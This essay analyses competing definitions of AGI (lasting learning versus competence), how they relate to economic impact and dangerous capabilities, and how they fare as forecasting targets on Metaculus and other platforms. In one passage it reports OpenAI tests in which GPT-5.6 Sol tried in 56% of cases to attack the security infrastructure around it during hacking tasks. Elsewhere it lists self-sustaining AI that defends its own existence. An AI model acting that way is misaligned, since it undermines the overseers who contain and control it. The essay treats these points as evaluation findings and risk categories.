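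A brilliant doctor who can no longer form new memories is a problem for the learning view. She can still reason through an unfamiliar case, though she will forget it by evening. Most people would still call her intelligent, which counts against making lasting learning a condition of intelligence. However, her competence would slowly go out of date as new drugs replaced the ones she knew. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

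### Learning that lasts

Current language models resemble the doctor, since they can learn during a session but usually keep little of what they learn. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls the lack of continual learning (learning that accumulates with use) a "huge bottleneck". He had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. When he co-wrote essays with a model, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

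Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away after the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Notes also leave things out. He found that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because its summary of the earlier work left out why the improvement had been made.

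The comparison is fair for skills that are hard to put into words, but less so for a client's preferences or the rules of a project, which people write down too. It is also based on one user's experience with models from mid-2025. Later models seem much better at learning within a session, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. But those games don't test whether a model remembers anything the next day, and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage.

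A company could try to close the gap by retraining its model every month on everything users had taught it. Between updates, each copy's ability would stay constant, and Wang contrasts constant ability with intelligence. The service as a whole would still adapt, because its experience would change it. Whether this arrangement satisfies his definition depends on whether "the system" means one copy or the whole operation, including the engineers, and on whether a month's delay counts as real time.

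The service could also learn a great deal despite being a poor learner. Suppose it needs 100 corrections to learn something an employee learns from one. If a million users each made one correction a month, it could still learn 10,000 things a month. Patel expects this pooling to be a great advantage once models can learn on the job, because a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

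He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told him on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was still a decade away, with problems that were "tractable" but "still difficult". A month later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is a different complaint, because a model could remember every lesson and still apply it badly to new cases.

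*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI companies were paying for environments that train models in particular skills, such as using Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. The second conclusion assumes the learning view, because on the competence view enough trained skills could add up to AGI. The first is also hasty, because training can still help a model that learns on the job, as medical school helps doctors.

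### Whether competence is enough

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that language models already have human-level intelligence. They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and use clear cases such as humans to determine what is "sufficient" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*).

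According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they consider three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that the best models have reached the first two, and note that few humans reach the third. They also reject "instant learning" as a requirement because it would hold machines to a higher standard than individual people.

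Their argument relies on the premise that we judge people by what they can do. A defender of competence could add that learning is unnecessary because enough competence covers nearly every task and truly new tasks are rare.

People's skills are good evidence of intelligence partly because people have to learn them. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player, unlike Deep Blue, must have used a general ability to learn it. Wang argues that IQ tests work for people because they start with similar innate abilities, so the better problem-solver must be the better learner, whereas engineers can prepare a computer for the test and leave it unable to learn anything else. Maudlin compares judging intelligence by performance to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is enough until the shopper hears that someone has been making convincing fakes and has to check more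 closely.

Two other replies to the *Nature* comment make stronger claims. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the statistical prediction of tokens already explains what language models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence. This argument seems too broad, since a complete explanation of the brain would then remove the reason for calling people intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also isn't enough to determine which problems it will solve.

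Salvaggio objects that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular, because developers design models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought. This is a good objection to using conversation as evidence, but it is weaker for new mathematical problems, because sounding convincing doesn't make a wrong proof correct.

Even if acquired competence can cover nearly every task, that may not be enough for a whole job. Suppose a system can already handle 99% of the tasks that might come up, and 20 independent tasks come up each week. It has an 82% chance of getting through a week without an unfamiliar task, but only about one chance in 23,000 of getting through a 50-week year. How much this matters depends on whether the system notices the unfamiliar task and can ask for help.

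Wang partly supports the claim about novelty. He writes that a fixed ability is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Learning is worth having in environments between these extremes. But how rare novelty is depends on how one describes the task. Video editing is a familiar task, but everyone who starts a job in it is new to editing for that particular audience and employer.

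### Whether learning is enough

The learning view also rests on doubtful premises, including that skill without efficient learning isn't intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks reply, in a passage quoted on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They are right about chess, but the faster learner would probably adapt sooner if the rules changed. Elisa Freschi replies in the comments that children need so little data compared with language models that they must be recognising patterns, while the models rely on sheer quantity. The gap suggests different processes, but it doesn't show that the models' abilities are worse.

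Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, offer a better counterexample. Bees navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements, so they rarely lack the means to find their way. Crosby and Shevlin call such a system a "Resilient Expert". They think a Resilient Expert could have ample knowledge and resources in every domain and still be intelligent, though it would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition.

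Another premise is that a good learner can acquire whatever it lacks, though this takes time, suitable experience and often a teacher. Wang's program, NARS, has few built-in problem-solving skills and is meant to acquire them from experience, so by his definition it could be intelligent before it could do anything useful. Crosby and Shevlin also describe a "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed himself. They think most people are Fragile Geniuses, because most would struggle to find food or build shelter without their culture's knowledge and technology. They therefore want Wang's definition to give more weight to the tasks a system can perform.

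Defenders of the learning view can object that no list of skills is complete, but no test can cover everything a system might learn either. Legg and Hutter recommend "dynamic" tests, in which the examiner sets a problem, gives feedback and sees whether the next attempt improves. These tests are fairer than ordinary IQ tests to people with little schooling, but they cost more and leave more room for the examiner's bias. Legg and Hutter expect that automating the examiner would solve both problems for machines.

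### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. Researchers can test how much a model retains a week after a lesson, how often a job requires something the model has never encountered, and whether written notes make up for a weak memory.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus dispute the *Nature* comment partly on factual grounds. They cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If stronger models stopped failing in this way, that part of their case would no longer hold.

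They also object that the comment redefines AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in new situations rather than success on fixed tests. Early researchers did stress flexibility, but there was no single original standard, since participants at the 2009 workshop couldn't agree on a definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but its author thinks the question itself is the bigger problem.

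The dispute over the forgetful doctor is purely about the term "generally intelligent". Both sides know exactly what she can and can't do, and no experiment could settle whether the term applies to her. The dispute between Patel and the *Nature* paper is also largely about the term. Patel calls the model behind a coding tool "baby general intelligence" while denying that AGI is close, and the *Nature* paper accepts that models may learn less efficiently than people.

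The two views come closer together if the list of competences includes learning. The *Nature* comment starts from a definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Learning a new job over six months is such a task, and a model that forgets every session can't do it. Chollet likewise accepts that a task can demonstrate intelligence if it consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. The remaining disagreement is over how much this failure should count against a system. It lowers the AGI Score by at most a few points, or by ten if the system can store nothing at all, but it rules out AGI under Patel's standard.

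To choose between such standards, Wang borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a working definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. He concedes that the criteria conflict and that researchers weight them differently. For example, calling the doctor intelligent fits ordinary usage, but researchers trying to build a machine that improves with experience may find Wang's definition more fruitful.

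## How these definitions relate to economic impact and dangerous capabilities

Researchers may choose a definition of AGI because it leads to good research. Governments and employers usually want one they can use to recognize when AI is about to change the economy or become dangerous. A definition can serve that purpose only if both a system that met it would bring these effects and the effects would not arrive before such a system did.

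### Effects without AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues list AGI as one of seven types of "strategically relevant AI" and write that some of the other types can arrive before or after it.

| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence |
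| AGI | Match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities |
| Recursive AI | Carry out all of AI research and development without people, producing much more advanced systems |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Superintelligence and replacement AI could hardly come before AGI, because either would match an educated adult at nearly everything. Types of AI that need only some human abilities could come first.

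Cybersecurity is the most prominent example. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of its decision describes the first ability. The designation alone doesn't show that Astra is a cyberwarfare AI, which would have to conduct whole campaigns against infrastructure. The assessment is also OpenAI's own, though OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

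Whether Astra shows that danger can precede AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Astra would probably fall short of a full AGI Score, but OpenAI's president believes the company has reached AGI.

Persuasion is a clearer case because the models involved were older. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, measured people's agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

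In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so it was far from AGI by ARC Prize's standard.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. The AGI Score gives no extra credit for writing faster than an average educated adult, so it doesn't measure this advantage.

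The models' effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. The participants had also agreed to take part in an online study, so a model might have more trouble holding the attention of people who hadn't volunteered. Still, persuasion isn't among the seven types, which suggests that a list of dangerous types can miss important capabilities.

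AI is also speeding up AI research without meeting the definition of recursive AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At this level, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any of the work measured. Anthropic produced the figure itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and it doesn't measure how much faster research is progressing.

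METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is roughly right, much of the acceleration that people associate with recursive AI can come earlier, while AI is still mostly assisting human researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

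The extent of the acceleration is disputed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, says that rapid acceleration leading to extremely dangerous systems is possible, but that experts disagree about how likely it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

AI has also begun to affect the economy before there is agreement that any system is AGI. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its staff grew a little more than fivefold. The effects were harder to see across the economy as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly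 20% from 2024, but that large-scale job losses had not appeared in overall employment data.

### AGI without the effects

A system could score 100% on the AGI Score and still have little economic impact. If it cost $200 an hour to run and the worker it would replace cost $30, few employers would switch. The system might also need training, as an educated adult who has never studied accounting would before auditing a company. The AGI Score leaves out such occupational knowledge by design.

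Economic impact also depends on reliability. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Accounting for these failures cut Anthropic's forecasts of productivity gains roughly in half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The data came from November 2025, so later models may fail less often.

Reliable success at one stage of a job may add little to the final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers who used successive kinds of AI tool. They compared each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on rose 50%, and software releases rose 30%. In four app marketplaces, however, total use of new apps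 in their first three months did not rise.

The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous coding agents, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

The researchers explain the gap by human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights,

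Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and Y is finished software. All three start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, finished software rises by 21%. If the amount of code triples, it rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Companies that use AI heavily have run into similar limits. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people.

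These findings explain why better performance on one task can have little effect on output. They are weaker evidence that AGI would have little effect, because a system that could also review, test and release the code would remove the bottlenecks in the formula. But some limits would remain, because customers have limited time to try new apps and a company may require a human signature whatever the software can do.

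### What each definition leaves out

Each definition can miss economic and dangerous effects because of how it calculates its result:

- Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives almost all the weight to simple environments. Suppose the shortest description of a realistic office network takes a million bits. Its weight is then 2^(−1,000,000), so the difference between an agent that fails completely there and one that succeeds completely would first show up at about the 301,000th decimal place of the score.
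- Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency divides by prior knowledge and experience. A system that learned to attack networks from an enormous amount of training data could get a low score, but its victims wouldn't care how it had learned.
- Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' generality metric can give a perfect score to a harmless system that does only very easy tasks, and a low one to a specialist in one dangerous field.
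- The AGI Score stops at the level of a proficient adult, so expert skill in virology or hacking adds no points.
- Google DeepMind's profiles compare systems with a sample of ordinary adults. A system that outperforms everyone in the sample gets the same percentile whether it is slightly better than the best person or a thousand times better.

The 2009 roadmap's employment goal, to build a system that can learn to do most paid jobs, comes closest to measuring economic impact. But it doesn't require the system to be cheaper than the people who do those jobs now.

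Averages and pass marks also hide the fact that an employer needs a system to succeed nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. A system that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a payroll system that worked 20% of the time would be worthless. An uneven, unreliable system can therefore become dangerous before it becomes useful to employers, at least where failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed.

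### The case for a closer link

One could argue that the definitions are more closely related to these effects than the examples suggest. Many safety researchers worry about systems that are very good at achieving goals, including goals people don't want them to pursue, and universal intelligence measures this ability. Its weights make it a poor way to compare two hackers, but an agent that learned well in a huge range of environments would probably do well in complicated ones too. AIXI, the theoretical maximum, would be dangerous if it had the wrong goal.

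This argument is convincing for agents near the top of the scale. For less capable agents, it leaves out whether they will use their abilities harmfully. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did, though Astra is the more capable hacker. OpenAI ran these tests itself and they covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so they don't establish how Astra behaves elsewhere, but they show that ability and behaviour need separate measurements.

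The corresponding argument for Chollet's definition is that no employer can list every future task, so how quickly a system learns should predict how well it does in a new job. Fast learning would also matter for safety, because a model that retained what it learned could show no dangerous skills when tested and acquire them a month later.

Learning speed alone is not enough to predict job performance. Suppose a fast learner completes 40% of its tasks correctly in its first week and improves by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 100%. A trained specialist stays at 90%. The learner matches the specialist's success rate in week 6 but doesn't make up for its earlier failures until week 21. For a three-month project, the employer should choose the specialist. If the learner forgets everything each weekend, it never catches up.

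There is little evidence for the prediction. Intelligence tests predict how well people do at school, but this depends on correlations between human abilities that may not hold in machines. Astra improved on ARC-AGI-3 without a matching gain on a general index, but this is only one comparison, and the index doesn't measure learning on the job. A direct test would place models with similar starting knowledge in unfamiliar jobs for several weeks and check whether their earlier learning scores predicted their improvement. No published study appears to have done this.

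The table gives the most one could reasonably infer about each kind of impact if a system met a definition, or scored highly on one that has no threshold.

| Definition | Jobs and output | Misuse in a specialised field | Faster AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Little, except near the maximum | Little, except near the maximum | Little, except near the maximum | Skill at pursuing goals, but not which goals |
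| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Large effects, if learning is cheap and lasts | The system could acquire new skills after testing | Likely, if it can learn research | Old safety tests may go out of date |
| Generality metric | Which tasks it will fail, if difficulty is known | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AGI Score | Broad ability at mental tasks, at an unknown price | Nothing about expert skills | Useful assistance, but not expert research | Nothing about its goals |
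| DeepMind's profiles | Broad ability, with weaknesses visible | Little about expert skills | Useful assistance, but not expert research | Little about its goals |
| The 2009 employment goal | Large effects, if cheaper than people | Possible, since some paid jobs require such skills | Possible, since AI research is a paid job | Nothing about its goals |

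## Whether these definitions can serve as forecasting targets

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive relies on somebody deciding, eventually, that it has. A forecast outcome is a resolvable target if independent judges, following a procedure fixed in advance, would agree on whether it has happened. That requires:

- a threshold
- a public procedure, including the settings of the test as well as its contents
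- a named judge, with a way to settle disputes
- a fixed version of the test and its scoring rules
- resistance to training for the test
- a verdict that would stay the same under other reasonable methods

A forecasting question will usually resolve if it specifies a threshold, a procedure, a judge and a fixed version of the test. But if developers can train for the test, or a small change in method reverses the result, the answer may be weak evidence of general intelligence.

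### The DAF-AGI scores

Aguilera Briones designed the DAF-AGI framework for the related task of judging public claims that AGI has arrived. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people would agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition demands breadth, whether it states what role autonomy plays, whether it specifies a standard of comparison, and whether its rule keeps the same meaning over time.

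| Type of definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (an earlier Google DeepMind scheme) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric (the AGI Score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
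| Skill acquisition (Chollet, through ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate governance audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it or hear an appeal, and who may change the rule. The audit is not scored, because a company's interest in a verdict doesn't make its definition wrong.

One author assigned all the scores, and nobody has tested whether a second rater would agree. Aguilera Briones also expects forecasters and regulators to weight the criteria differently, because forecasters need something they can predict and regulators need a standard the public can accept.

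The high marks for having an agreed test look too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade a system for the AGI Score, and one model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The framework has no separate criterion for whether a verdict stays the same when the method changes, so the table barely reflects this weakness.

### A draft question for each definition

Nobody could resolve the question "Will any AI system score above 0.5 on universal intelligence before 2030?", because no program can compute the score and its value depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter also attach no special meaning to 0.5 or any other value.

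A related test that people can run would make a better forecasting target. For example, the question "Will any language model reach 250 bits on C-test ONE before 2028, with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine?" has a threshold and a procedure. The reference model is also unusually easy to keep fixed, because anyone can save a copy of an open model. But nothing connects 250 bits with general intelligence, and the test covers only continuing letter sequences.

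Skill-acquisition efficiency also needs a proxy measure, since nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real model. The obvious forecasting question is "Will any model score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027?" By ARC Prize's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on its launch day, so the question would have resolved yes only if it accepted Provider Adapter scores.

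A careful author would name the harness, the set of games, the judge and the date of the scoring rules. The date matters because ARC Prize has already changed its human baseline once. Naming the harness could still cause trouble because ARC Prize's list of results doesn't show which harness produced each score, so the judge would have to ask.

The AGI Score sets its own threshold at 100%, but two honest graders could differ by several points over whether an assistant's saved notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues corrected GPT-5's total from 58% to 57%, which would have reversed the answer to a forecasting question with a threshold of 58%.

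A bigger risk is that nobody does the grading. The definition's website had no scores for 2026 models in August, so a question that relied on it would resolve as no by default, even if some system had already reached the threshold. The question writer should therefore recruit, say, three graders in advance, settle the rule on notes, and use the median of their totals.

A draft forecasting question about generality across difficulty might be "Will any system solve at least 95% of tasks at every difficulty up to level 5?" This question is meaningless without an agreed scale of difficulty, because the system that counts as the most general can change from one reasonable scale to another.

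A forecasting question could use the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues, but their test has too few items near level 5. GPT-4o rated the existing items, so new ones would need a different rater if OpenAI withdrew that model.

Lists of human competencies vary in how well they serve as forecasting targets. Google DeepMind's profiles can't yet support a forecasting question because the tests for several faculties don't exist. Of the tests listed in the 2009 roadmap, the coffee test comes closest. A forecaster could ask, "Will one robot make coffee in at least nine of ten randomly chosen, unfamiliar homes before 2030?" Answering that would require only a judge and ten willing households, although developers could still prepare a robot narrowly for the task.

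### The Metaculus questions

The best-known forecasts of AGI come from two questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier one in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves an early wording, under which a single system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots
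- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

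The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that by February 2026 models had passed every test except the Atari game. He credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Even if he is right about each, passes by three different models don't show that one unified system can pass all three tests. A newer model probably could, but somebody would have to test it.

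The Turing test leaves the most room for dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Outsiders can't check the limit on SAT exams in the training data unless a company discloses that data, and later copies of the question omit the limit.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", dates from August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market that uses play money, gives its four tests:

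- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it.
- It controls a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of the MMLU knowledge test, and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

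The wording that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026 omits the 75% floor, which can change the answer. MMLU has 57 subjects, and a model that scored 92% in 56 of them and 30% in the other would average about 91%. It would pass the MMLU test under the later wording but fail it under the earlier one.

Leading models probably already reach the required MMLU average. The robot requirement is the likely obstacle. Developers have also moved on to newer coding tests, so someone may have to run APPS specially.

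A vote by the author and two experts can settle this question too, but so can a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers. The governance audit is useful here because accepting developers' statements lets a company with an interest in the verdict certify its own system. OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, but this didn't count as such a statement because he didn't claim that Astra had passed the four tests.

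The median forecasts have moved in opposite directions. The table combines earlier and later copies of the two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
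| 15 March 2026 | Not available | September 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the median forecast for general AI moved about 20 months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved more than four months later. The pace of progress alone doesn't easily explain this. If Mollick is right that only an old Atari game remains, the forecast for weakly general AI partly depends on when someone bothers to have a model play it.

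The range of forecasts supports this reading. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the answer would be a date before 23 September 2026. Those dates were still possible because the official date is when a qualifying system's abilities first became public, even if the judges decide later. Forecasters apparently saw a fair chance that weakly general AI already existed and nobody had confirmed it, although some of that probability may come from forecasts that people never updated.

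80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers the definition of general AI both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags behind, so a system could do remote office jobs or help with scientific research before it could build the model car the definition requires. It is too lax because none of the tests requires long projects or new scientific insights, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

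Forecasts also depend on who makes them. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political events, gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048 under the same definition. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so part of the gap reflects later progress.

### Questions about scores, claims and opinions

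Metaculus also has a question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. In October 2026, the median forecast among 755 forecasters was 96.5%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. The top score on ARC Prize's list had reached 95.8% by November, which leaves little to predict. There seems to be no comparable question about the AGI Score.

Other questions depend on what someone says about a system rather than on a test of it. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved as no. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence has been achieved*, which ran to 31 July 2026, required a formal government announcement that used the words "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI", and excluded claims by companies.

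Questions about whether a company will announce AGI are easy to judge when nobody makes a claim, but harder when someone makes a vague one. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11–15% chance of announcing AGI the next year. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether the personal belief OpenAI's president expressed at Astra's launch counted as a company announcement.

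For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

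The two groups were forecasting different events, so the gap of about 20 years between this forecast and the Metaculus median of November 2030 doesn't necessarily mean they disagree. A system could pass the four Metaculus tests long before it outperformed top lawyers, accountants and engineers.

Panel questions are easy to misread. In another LEAP question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a particular scenario best matched the state of AI. The Institute's report presented the average answer, 23%, as the scenario's probability. The Institute corrected the wording after critics objected, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the scenario would have no chance of winning a majority.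 The AGI question avoids this problem because it concerns a majority.

### When a test becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. If an AGI verdict affects investment or regulation, as Aguilera Briones expects, developers have a strong reason to aim for it.

Training a system for the test could satisfy a forecasting question's criteria without making the system more general. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* makes this point about the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. Somebody could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as one unified system because the same network would do everything, but it would be no more general than before and might be worse at unrelated tasks.

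Developers can also run a test repeatedly and report the best result. Suppose a model averages 82% and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. It has about a 7% chance of reaching 85% in a single run, but about a 75% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. A forecasting question about the "highest score achieved" directly rewards repeated runs, whereas one about the average of five runs would not.

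Hidden test sets don't stop developers from training on similar tasks. They also conflict with the need for a public procedure, because outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the tasks. The keeper could reduce the need for trust by publishing the tasks after the forecasting question closes.

Successor benchmarks are less vulnerable to training for a familiar format, as the low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. But scores on different versions aren't comparable, so Aguilera Briones gives the ARC-AGI series only a partial mark for stability, even though ARC Prize introduced the new version openly.

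Forecasters could specify a rule for choosing the test instead of naming one. For example, they could ask whether any model released before a new version of ARC-AGI will match the median human on that version. Developers couldn't have trained those models on a format that didn't exist yet. But the test's designers could choose tasks they know current models do poorly on, so a "no" might reflect the designers' skill at finding weaknesses more than a general failure to learn.

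Judging panels can refuse to reward a system that was obviously trained for the test, and they reduce the effect of individual mistakes. If three judges each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply when the judges disagree about what "general" means, because then there is no right answer and the choice of judges decides the outcome. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because such experts are "biased".

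Combining several criteria makes it harder to pass through narrow preparation, but it raises the risk of failing a system that deserves to pass. A system with an independent 90% chance on each of four tests has only a 66% chance of passing them all. The resolution date also depends on whichever criterion is met last, which on Metaculus may be assembling the model Ferrari. Adding tests also makes it more likely that one will become obsolete before the question resolves.

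### Clean answers and meaningful ones

None of these remedies removes the trade-off between precision and relevance. A question about the top score on ARC-AGI-2 can be resolved precisely, but nobody would treat the answer as the arrival of AGI. A majority vote of a large expert panel comes much closer to what people want to know, but the panelists may change their standards over the decades, and two panels might vote differently on the same system. The Metaculus bundles have some of both problems, since they include outdated tests and still need judges to settle disputes.

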